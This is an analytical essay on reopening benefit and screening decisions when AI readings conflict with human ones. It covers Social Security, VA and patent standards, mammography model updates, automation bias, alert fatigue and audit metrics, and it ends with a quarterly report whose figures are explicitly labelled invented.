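Under the Social Security Administration's *Conditions for reopening*, the agency may reopen a decision for any reason within 12 months of notifying the claimant of its initial determination. After that it needs good cause, and after four years it can reopen only on narrow grounds, such as fraud. It can also correct a decision against the claimant at any time if the decision contains a clerical error or an error "on the face of the evidence". For Supplemental Security Income, a means-tested benefit, the good-cause period ends after two years instead of four.

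eCFR's *Good cause for reopening* lists new and material evidence, a clerical error in calculating benefits, and an error that the evidence clearly shows on its face. A change of legal interpretation is not good cause.

Under the Social Security Administration's staff manual, *Good Cause for Reopening*, overlooking an important medical report or obviously misinterpreting an X-ray can be an error on the face of the evidence, but a "difference in inference drawn from the evidence" is not. New and material evidence must have been absent from the file, concern the period already decided, and show facts that would have changed the conclusion. The agency's *Reopening for Good Cause* gives the example of an official who expected a broken hip to heal within 12 months. Later medical records showing that it didn't heal in that time count as new and material evidence.

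According to the manual, staff may still need to investigate further when evidence casts doubt on a decision but is not strong enough to reopen it.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) treats challenges differently depending on whether they include new evidence. Under eCFR's *Supplemental claims*, a veteran with new and relevant evidence can file a supplemental claim at any time, and the VA then decides the claim again using all the evidence. Evidence is new if it wasn't in the record before, and relevant if it tends to prove or disprove something at issue.

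Even without new evidence, a veteran can challenge a final decision at any time for "clear and unmistakable error", meaning an error so plain that reasonable people could not disagree that it changed the result. Reviewers consider only the record and the law as they stood at the time of that decision. A new diagnosis that "corrects" an earlier one does not qualify, and neither does a disagreement about how to weigh the facts.

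A VA office may also later conclude that it should have decided a case differently on the same evidence. Under the regulations, this is a difference of opinion, and the office generally has to recommend the change to the VA's Central Office rather than make it itself. This is a useful model for disagreements over AI-assisted interpretations, because it sends a doubtful case to someone more senior without treating the earlier decision as an obvious mistake.

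Patent law sets a lower standard for starting a review. Anyone asking the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to re-examine a patent must raise "a substantial new question of patentability" based on earlier patents or publications. USPTO's *Criteria for Deciding Request Filed under 35 U.S.C. 302* defines a question as substantial if a reasonable examiner would be likely to find the earlier patent or publication important. The examiner need not expect to reject the patent.

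A publication that the patent office has already considered can raise a new question if the request for reexamination presents it in a new light, with a material new argument or interpretation. Another publication that only repeats what the examiner already considered is not enough. A court's clarification of the legal test is not enough either, unless the request also offers a new way of looking at the old material, as USPTO's *Substantial New Question of Patentability* explains.

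### New evidence or a difference of opinion?

None of these rules mentions AI readings. Suppose that in March 2024 an agency refuses Paul's disability claim because its examiner considers an X-ray of his spine normal. In December 2026 Paul's lawyer runs new software on the same X-ray, and it marks a probable fracture.

Paul can argue that the software's output is new evidence. It didn't exist in 2024, so it can't have been in the file. If the software rarely marks healthy spines, its mark makes a fracture more likely. The output therefore seems to meet the VA's definition, which requires only that the evidence wasn't already in the record and that it tends to prove something. If the agency would accept a second radiologist's report on the X-ray, it would need a reason to refuse the output of software that reads such X-rays more accurately.

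The agency can reply that the X-ray is the same one its examiner saw. Social Security's definition requires evidence that shows facts, and a fracture score is an inference from an image already in the file. If a new output were enough to reopen a case, no decision would be final. Paul could try one model after another until one marked a fracture, and the agency could do the same to stop paying somebody else.

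The agency has the better argument if Paul has only a score or a verdict, but Paul does if the output leads someone to a feature that the examiner never addressed. The patent rule separates these situations well. If a radiologist follows the software's mark and reports that one vertebra is wedge-shaped, Paul has raised a new question about an old X-ray, and anyone can check it by looking. If the examiner had already noted the wedge shape and judged it harmless, the output only conflicts with that judgment, and Paul would need evidence that the software is more reliable on such X-rays.

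The table applies the benefit rules to Paul's case, assuming for the last two rows that he is a veteran.

| Rule | The software's verdict alone | A radiologist confirms an obvious fracture that the examiner overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security, first 12 months | Possible, since any reason is enough | Possible |
| Social Security, up to four years | Probably not, because it is a difference in inference | Probably, as an error on the face of the evidence |
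| Social Security, after four years | Probably not | Possibly, on the same ground, because the decision went against Paul |
| Veterans' supplemental claim | Arguable | Probably, because the report is new to the record |
| Veterans' clear and unmistakable error | No | Only if no reasonable person could deny the fracture or that it would have changed the result |

The agency should have to show more if it wants to use a new reading to take a benefit away. The VA can stop recognising that a disability resulted from service only if it proves that the original finding was clearly and unmistakably wrong. A changed diagnosis can be enough if a physician certifies that the old one was clearly erroneous in light of all the evidence, and summarises the reasons. The veteran then has 60 days to respond. If the veteran asks for a hearing within 30 days, payments continue until the VA decides. An AI output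 alone would not meet this standard, although it could prompt the physician to review the diagnosis.

### When the software is updated

A model update can create thousands of new disagreements at once. If the new model is more accurate, these disagreements may be evidence that officials got the facts wrong. That makes an update different from a change of legal interpretation, which is not good cause for reopening a case.

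*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10, on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%.

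That is a clear improvement, but it is little evidence about closed cases with a normal result, because radiologists had already found these cancers. The 200 interval cancers are more informative because they had been missed. The older version gave 90 of them the top score and the newer version gave it to 89, with 23 cancers gaining the top score and 24 losing it.

#### An archive of one million examinations

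The newer version would call at least 619 closed cases into question. It gave the top score to 642 more examinations than the older version did. Screen-detected cancers account for 47 of that increase, since 58 gained the top score and 11 lost it, which leaves a net increase of 595 among the other examinations. At least 24 interval cancers in this remaining group lost the top score, so at least 619 examinations in the group must have gained it.

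The real number is probably much higher, because healthy women's scores must also have risen and fallen. Larsen and colleagues report these changes only for cancers. About 27% of the interval cancers with a top score lost it. If the same share of top-scoring examinations lost the top score among all examinations other than screen-detected cancers, about 3,600 examinations gained it.

In an archive of one million similar examinations, that would mean 5,300 to 31,000 newly flagged cases, including about 195 interval cancers. But interval cancers by definition appear within two years, so if the archive covers ten years evenly, doctors have already diagnosed nearly all of them, and a review would mostly explain past misses.

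Reviewing the 200,000 examinations from the last two years could still find undiagnosed cancers. Between 1,050 and 6,100 of these examinations would be newly flagged, including about 39 interval cancers. In the Swiss programme that Subelack and colleagues studied, 63% of interval cancers appeared in the second year after screening. At that rate, about 23 of the 39 would still be undiagnosed on the day of the update. Each review would therefore have between a 0.4% and a 2.2% chance of involving an undiagnosed cancer. That is below the 3% threshold in the first cost example but well above the 0.12% threshold in the second, where a missed cancer counts for more.

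This estimate leaves out cancers that radiologists would find at the next screening, though a review could find some of them earlier. It also assumes that the archive's radiologists read every image. An update would matter more if software alone had cleared examinations with scores from 1 to 7. The older version gave 32 of the 737 screen-detected cancers a score in that range, and the newer version gave 16 of those 32 the top score. At that rate, a million examinations would include about 136 cancers that the older version would have cleared and the newer version would rate highly suspicious.

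Updates can also be frequent. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a developer that updated its system in months 9 and 15 of a monitoring period. The first update added a category for fibrocystic changes, which are benign, and the second added categories for inverted nipples and skin thickening. A service should therefore test a new version on past examinations with known outcomes before deciding whether to rescore the rest. It should also ask whether the developer trained the new version on any of those examinations.

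### What rereading finds

In the Swiss study by Subelack and colleagues, three radiologists reviewed 119 mammograms without knowing where the cancers were. They discussed any image that at least one of them found suspicious. They saw no sign of cancer in 82 of the mammograms and would have investigated the other 37 women further.

Subelack and colleagues call these cancers "potentially missed", but the original radiologists had noticed something in some of the cases. They had discussed 23 of the 37 in a consensus conference and ordered further investigations for 15, some of which included biopsies. Reopening the investigated cases would require more than a suspicious finding, because the first investigation had already addressed that suspicion.

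The AI system gave a score of 50 or more to 51% of the potentially missed cancers and to 13.4% of those in which the radiologists saw nothing. The comparison figure Subelack and colleagues give for women without cancer is also 13.4%, so the system flagged cancers with no visible sign no more often than it would flag healthy women. This weakens their conclusion that it can identify some cancers that people can't see. They also had no record of where each cancer was, so they couldn't check whether the system had marked the right place.

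The software gives a score of 50 or more to 13.4% of women without cancer, so a flag doesn't prove that a radiologist missed something. If a woman with cancer asks a lawyer to run the software on her old mammogram, a flag may be mistaken for such proof.

The opposite group is women with high AI scores who stayed healthy. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI models both placed in their top 5%. Two radiologists had originally called each one normal, and no cancer appeared within six years. About 70% of the AI marks were on calcifications alone.

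The reviewers had earlier mammograms for 60 of these 120 women. They scored 56 of those 60 examinations as normal, but only 35 of the 60 without earlier images. Of the other 25, they scored 24 as probably benign and one as intermediate suspicion. In Norway, either score from one radiologist is enough to send an examination to a consensus meeting. Reviewing an archive that has lost its earlier images would therefore produce many more false alarms. The sample contained no cancers by design, so it can't show how often a high score on an old negative mammogram is right.

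#### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more obvious after learning of it. A faint shadow looks more suspicious to a radiologist who knows that a tumour later appeared there. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) describes a pilot study that compared two ways of rereading mammograms taken before a cancer was found. Radiologists who knew they were looking at interval cancers called some of them positive more often than radiologists who came across them unannounced in their routine work.

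The bias can also make reviewers too relaxed. Martiniussen and colleagues' reviewers knew that none of the 120 women had cancer, which may have made them more willing to call an image normal. Reviewers who didn't know this might have sent even more of these women to a consensus meeting.

Researchers limit the bias in several ways. Subelack and colleagues mixed 90 normal mammograms with 242 from women with interval cancers. This helps, but the readers still had good reason to be suspicious, because nearly three quarters of the images came from women with cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had reviewers look at the screening mammogram before they saw the later one that led to the diagnosis.

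*Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, which concerns a layered form of mammography, describes a stricter sequence. Five radiologists first did blind readings of 110 negative examinations from women later diagnosed with cancer. All five called 53 of them normal, so the researchers classified those as true negatives and didn't review them again. The radiologists discussed only the other 57 with full knowledge of the diagnosis. A service that reopens a case because of a later cancer should follow the same sequence, so that an image every blind reader cleared isn't relabelled a missed cancer in hindsight.

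### Which old cases to reopen

After an update, a service could review every newly flagged case, review only those that meet a limit on age and severity, or notify people and let them request a review. The table applies these policies to the archive of one million examinations. Its figures for the last policy are based on the assumptions that the service notifies only women screened in the past two years and that 10% of them request a review, whatever their risk.

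| Policy | Reviews | Undiagnosed interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Review every newly flagged examination | 5,300 to 31,000 | About 23 |
| Review those from the last two years | 1,050 to 6,100 | About 23 |
| Notify the women screened in the last two years | 105 to 610 | About 2 |

For screening, the time limit is clearly the best of these. It requires about a fifth of the reviews and includes the same undiagnosed interval cancers, although reviewers would recognise only some of them. If two reviewers each took half a minute per case, as in most of the Scottish reviews, even 6,100 cases would take about 100 hours of their combined time. The service should start with the highest scores and make an exception to the time limit for women who have missed their next screening, because no newer mammogram has replaced the old one.

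It should also check its thresholds before it starts, because an archive usually contains images from several machines. In a Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each machine reduced the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Even so, the system would have at least doubled the share of cases that went to a consensus conference.

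Notification works badly in screening because a woman can't tell from a letter whether her mammogram is one of the few that matter. Thousands of women might worry, and those who asked for a review would not necessarily be those at risk. Notification works better for benefits, because claimants like Marta know at once whether a mistake applies to them and can often prove it. If an agency learns that its risk model often mistook loan repayments for income, it can write to everyone whose benefit it stopped because of such deposits. The agency should still review the most serious cases itself, because some people will have moved or won't open the letter.

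A time limit should depend on whether a correction can still help, not just on the decision's age. A mammogram from 2016 is usually out of date, but a person convicted in 2016 on a DNA interpretation may still be in prison. If a laboratory finds that its software handled the kind of DNA mixture in that case badly, the case deserves a review however old it is. If an agency refused a benefit ten years ago, it would have to weigh what the claimant is still losing against how hard it would be to establish the facts.

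A defect in the old software justifies a wider review than an improvement in the new version does. Suppose a supplier discovers that its software skipped one of the four images in every examination from a particular machine for three months. Those scores are closer to clerical errors than to interpretations. The service should rescore all the affected examinations, including those with low scores, and have a radiologist read any that no person has read.

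## Checking whether the procedure works

A service can easily count its reviews and the conclusions they changed, but those counts don't show whether reviewers changed the right ones. To check that, the service needs at least the six figures below, most of them calculated separately for cases that only the AI system flagged and cases that only a person flagged.

| Figure | How to calculate it | What it can show |
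|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Disagreements as a share of all cases | A sudden change suggests a new threshold, a software update or readers who copy the AI output |
| Share reopened | Reviews as a share of disagreements | Whether staff apply the triggering standard or let cases lapse |
| Share overturned in each direction | Changed conclusions as a share of reviews | Whether reviewers tend to side with one reader |
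| Errors found per 100 reviews | Confirmed errors, not just changed conclusions | Whether the reviews are worth their cost |
| Time per review | Median from the viewing log | Whether reviewers had time to look |
| Later outcomes | Errors that surface among conclusions left standing | What reviewers failed to correct |

### Interpreting a low overturn rate

Suppose two services each review 1,000 conclusions and change 20, all correctly, so both have an overturn rate of 2%. At the first, 25 of the 1,000 conclusions were wrong, so reviewers corrected 80% of the errors. At the second, 100 were wrong and reviewers corrected only 20% of them, perhaps because they defer to the original reader. Later outcomes reveal the difference, because 5 errors surface among the 980 unchanged conclusions at the first service and 80 at the second.

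In screening, these outcomes take years to appear. A quicker check is to plant old cases with known answers among the live ones, such as a mammogram showing a cancer that the AI system marked and a radiologist missed. If reviewers correct 40 of 50 planted errors, they probably correct between two thirds and nine tenths of similar errors. The service should also plant correct conclusions; otherwise, a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

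Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians override AI recommendations but warns against using that rate alone. A rate near zero may mean uncritical acceptance, an accurate model, easy cases or a workflow that gives clinicians no chance to disagree.

### Automation bias

Sánchez describes an experiment on automation bias in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested categories they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

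Readers can also be misled when the AI fails to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study of ten British screening readers, median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without its output and 39% with it. Both experiments contained far more AI errors than readers meet in practice, so the effect in ordinary screening may be smaller.

If readers adopt wrong AI outputs nearly as often as right ones, that is a sign the procedure isn't working. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, published the counts needed to check this for 109 clinicians who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas. The clinicians first diagnosed each lesion alone and later saw it again with an AI output and an explanation. When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, they switched to its diagnosis in 199 of 359 cases where the AI was right (55%) and 64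 of 146 where it was wrong (44%).

Some of those switches may not have been caused by the output, because people can make the same mistake as an AI system independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured this by hiding the output from some doctors. Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), while those who did not see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance. A service could hide the output in a small random share of cases and compare the results with those from the other cases.

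Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In a trial that Sánchez describes, physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. It may help if a service states how often the system is wrong rather than how often it is right. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, non-experts classified cell samples with AI advice. On the samples where the advice misled people, the average error rate was 13% among those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 20% among those told that it was right 80% of the time, and 29% among those told nothing.

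Reliance on AI may also weaken unaided reading. At four Polish centres, endoscopists working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison had no control group, so differences between the patients may explain the drop. A service that records first readings can track their accuracy at no extra cost.

### Habitual rejection

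The opposite failure is to reject AI output whether or not it is right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets covering tasks such as skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. People adopted an AI system's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them.

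The 80% alone does not show good judgement, because people who always kept their own answer would have scored 100% on wrong advice and 0% on correct advice. Reviewers show signs of habitual rejection when they dismiss correct outputs about as often as wrong ones, as the London pairs did with cancers that routine screening had missed.

Berger and colleagues also simulated asking a second person, who had not seen the AI output, to break the tie. The second person agreed with a correct AI answer in 71% of cases, about twice the 34% above, but rejected a wrong one in only 47%. Overall accuracy was higher with a tiebreaker because the AI system was right in most disagreements. The result could be different in screening, where most AI-only flags are false alarms.

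### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that people become less attentive to alerts because they have seen too many false ones. Sánchez cites an evaluation of a sepsis model used by hundreds of US hospitals. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so clinicians would see about seven false alarms for each true one. The evaluation didn't measure whether clinicians began ignoring the alerts.

A low share of correct alerts doesn't have to cause fatigue. Only about 9% of the alerts in PRAIM led to a cancer diagnosis, yet radiologists accepted 48% of them. But those 2,233 alerts were spread over 119 radiologists and 20 months, or about one per radiologist per month. A service should therefore track how many alerts each reader receives as well as the share that are correct. Fatigue is likely if acceptance and viewing time fall as alerts accumulate during a shift while the share of correct alerts stays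 the same. The service can test for this by planting cases at the start and end of shifts.

### Liability and avoided disagreements

Readers may also change their first reading so that no disagreement appears. Legal liability gives them a reason to do so, as Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues found in the first of the two jury experiments mentioned earlier, published in NEJM AI in 2025. Members of the public read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed finding. One group of 652 considered a brain bleed, and another of 682 considered lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

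| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI detected the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI detected it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists fared significantly worse when they missed a bleed that AI had flagged than when they missed it without AI. They did not fare significantly better when AI missed it too. A radiologist who knows this can protect themselves by agreeing with every positive output. Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have incentives not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then bear the cost of unnecessary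 tests.

The experiment measured the judgements of laypeople who read a short description, not how radiologists behave. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* comes closer to measuring radiologists' behaviour. The researchers gave eight chest X-rays of people without the disease a false AI result of "abnormal". Radiologists gave false positives 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when the AI result would be deleted and 86.0% when it would be kept. Most of the increase therefore came from seeing the wrong result. Keeping a record of it added a little more, but eight cases are weak evidence for that smaller effect.

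Some readers may avoid disagreeing with the AI by opening its result before entering their first reading. A log can reveal this if it records when the result was opened and if the readings entered afterward disagree with the AI less often than others do. If the viewer hides the result until the first reading is entered, cautious readers may instead flag anything the software might mark. They would then recall more patients in their first readings without finding more cancers.

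Deleting AI outputs would remove the evidence of disagreement but also make errors impossible to study. It is better to keep each output with the system's error rates, because disclosing those rates helped the radiologist's defence in the bleed case. Managers should avoid ranking radiologists by how often they disagree with the software, because that gives them another reason to hide disagreements.

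### False confirmation

None of the figures so far shows what happens when both readers agree and both are wrong. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, call such agreement false confirmation. They consider Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement hazardous because it leaves these cases unreviewed.

*Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) describes a study in which eleven physicians judged whether ten children were at risk of recurrent ear infections, with AI advice that was wrong in 40% of cases. False confirmations, where the AI agreed with a physician's wrong judgment, made up 22% of all diagnoses. The physicians accepted every one when they saw only the AI's answer. When it also gave an explanation, they questioned one case out of 48. The 22% reflects an unusually inaccurate AI system, but the physicians' failure to question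 false confirmations is a concern at any accuracy.

Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate how often both readers are wrong by multiplying their error rates, which assumes that the errors are independent. If each reader is right 90% of the time, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and if each is right 80% of the time, in 4%. In the melanoma study, the AI system was wrong in 19.6% of readings and the clinicians, before seeing its output, in 33.8%. Multiplying these gives 6.6%, or about 100 of the 1,508 readings. The counts in Wies and colleagues' table show 150, so the estimate was a third too low, probably because some lesions misled both readers.

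Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest on-screen reminders that an AI confirmation could be wrong, but a reminder that made people doubt every agreement could do more harm than good. In the melanoma data, when the clinicians and the AI system agreed, clinicians who changed their diagnosis on the second viewing corrected 19 errors but introduced 58. These changes may only reflect inconsistency between two viewings at least two weeks apart.

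#### How many agreed cases to check

A better remedy is to have someone else check a random sample of the cases on which the readers agreed. The service should mix these with disputed cases so that the reviewer doesn't know the readers agreed.

Let p be the share of agreed cases that are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen case is right is 1 − p, and the chance that all n cases in a sample are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error, the service needs to reduce that to 5%:

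n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of agreed cases are wrong, a service needs to review 299 randomly chosen cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives approximately the same number. If a caseworker and a risk model agreed on 50,000 benefit files, finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would still be compatible with about 500 wrong decisions. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the service needs to review about 600 cases.

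For screening, 300 is far too few. In the earlier example with the lower AI threshold, the radiologist and the AI system both cleared 30 women with cancer per 100,000 if their errors were independent, and 75 if their misses were correlated. That is about 0.03% to 0.08% of the women both cleared, so the service would have to reread about 3,600 to 9,100 mammograms for a 95% chance of including at least one missed cancer. It would learn more from cancers that appear later. In the meantime, it can reread images with AI scores just below the operating threshold, where missed cancers are more likely, but it shouldn't apply that group's error rate to all cases where the radiologist and the AI agreed.

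### A sample quarterly report

The figures below are invented. They describe a service in which one radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram, and two reviewers examine every disagreement. The service lowered the AI operating threshold on 1 July. The planted cases are past cancers that the AI system flagged and a radiologist missed. The other rows exclude these cases.

| Figure | April–June | July–September |
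|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Only the AI system flagged | 250 | 400 |
| Only the radiologist flagged | 520 | 500 |
| Disagreement rate | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Share of disagreements reopened | 100% | 100% |
| AI-only flags: women recalled after review | 30 (12%) | 20 (5%) |
| AI-only flags: cancers found | 10 (4.0 per 100 reviews) | 7 (1.8 per 100 reviews) |
| Radiologist-only flags: recalls cancelled | 208 (40%) | 200 (40%) |
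| Median time per review | 55 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Planted cancers that reviewers recalled | 26 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| First readings entered after opening the AI result | 200 (1%) | 1,400 (7%) |
| Agreed normal cases reread | 300, no cancers found | 300, no cancers found |
| AI-only flags dismissed two years earlier: later cancers | 5 of 230 | 6 of 240 |

The service's manager might attribute the fall in recalls from 12% to 5% to the lower threshold, which produces more false flags. An auditor would look at the planted cases, which the threshold doesn't affect. Reviewers recalled 65% of them in the spring and 35% in the summer, a drop unlikely to be due to chance if the two sets were equally difficult. In the summer, they also had 60% more AI-only flags to review and spent less than half as long on each case. That suggests alert fatigue, and the auditor should check whether reviewers missed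 more planted cancers late in their sessions.

The reviewers found 7 cancers among the AI-only flags. If they recognised only 35% of the cancers there, as with the planted cases, there were about 20 in total, and about 13 of the 380 women whose flags they dismissed have cancer. That is 3.4%, above the 3% threshold for a review in the first cost example. Fresh reviewers should therefore reread all 380 cases now, even though live cases may be easier or harder than the planted ones.

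The 1,400 first readings that radiologists entered after opening the AI result also need an explanation. Suppose 1.5% of these readings disagreed with the AI output, compared with 4.7% of the others. Some radiologists may be avoiding disputes, or the viewer at one site may have stopped hiding the result. The auditor should find out which before blaming anyone, and leave these readings out of any estimate of how often the two readers independently agree.

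Finding no errors in the sample of 300 agreed cases provides almost no reassurance. The result is still compatible with an error rate of 1%, which would mean 188 missed cancers among the 18,800 women whom both readers cleared. That is more than the total of about 120 cancers the service would expect among all 20,000 women at a base rate of 0.6%.

The last row looks stable, but it describes reviews from 2024. The cancers that reviewers missed this summer will not appear there until 2028.
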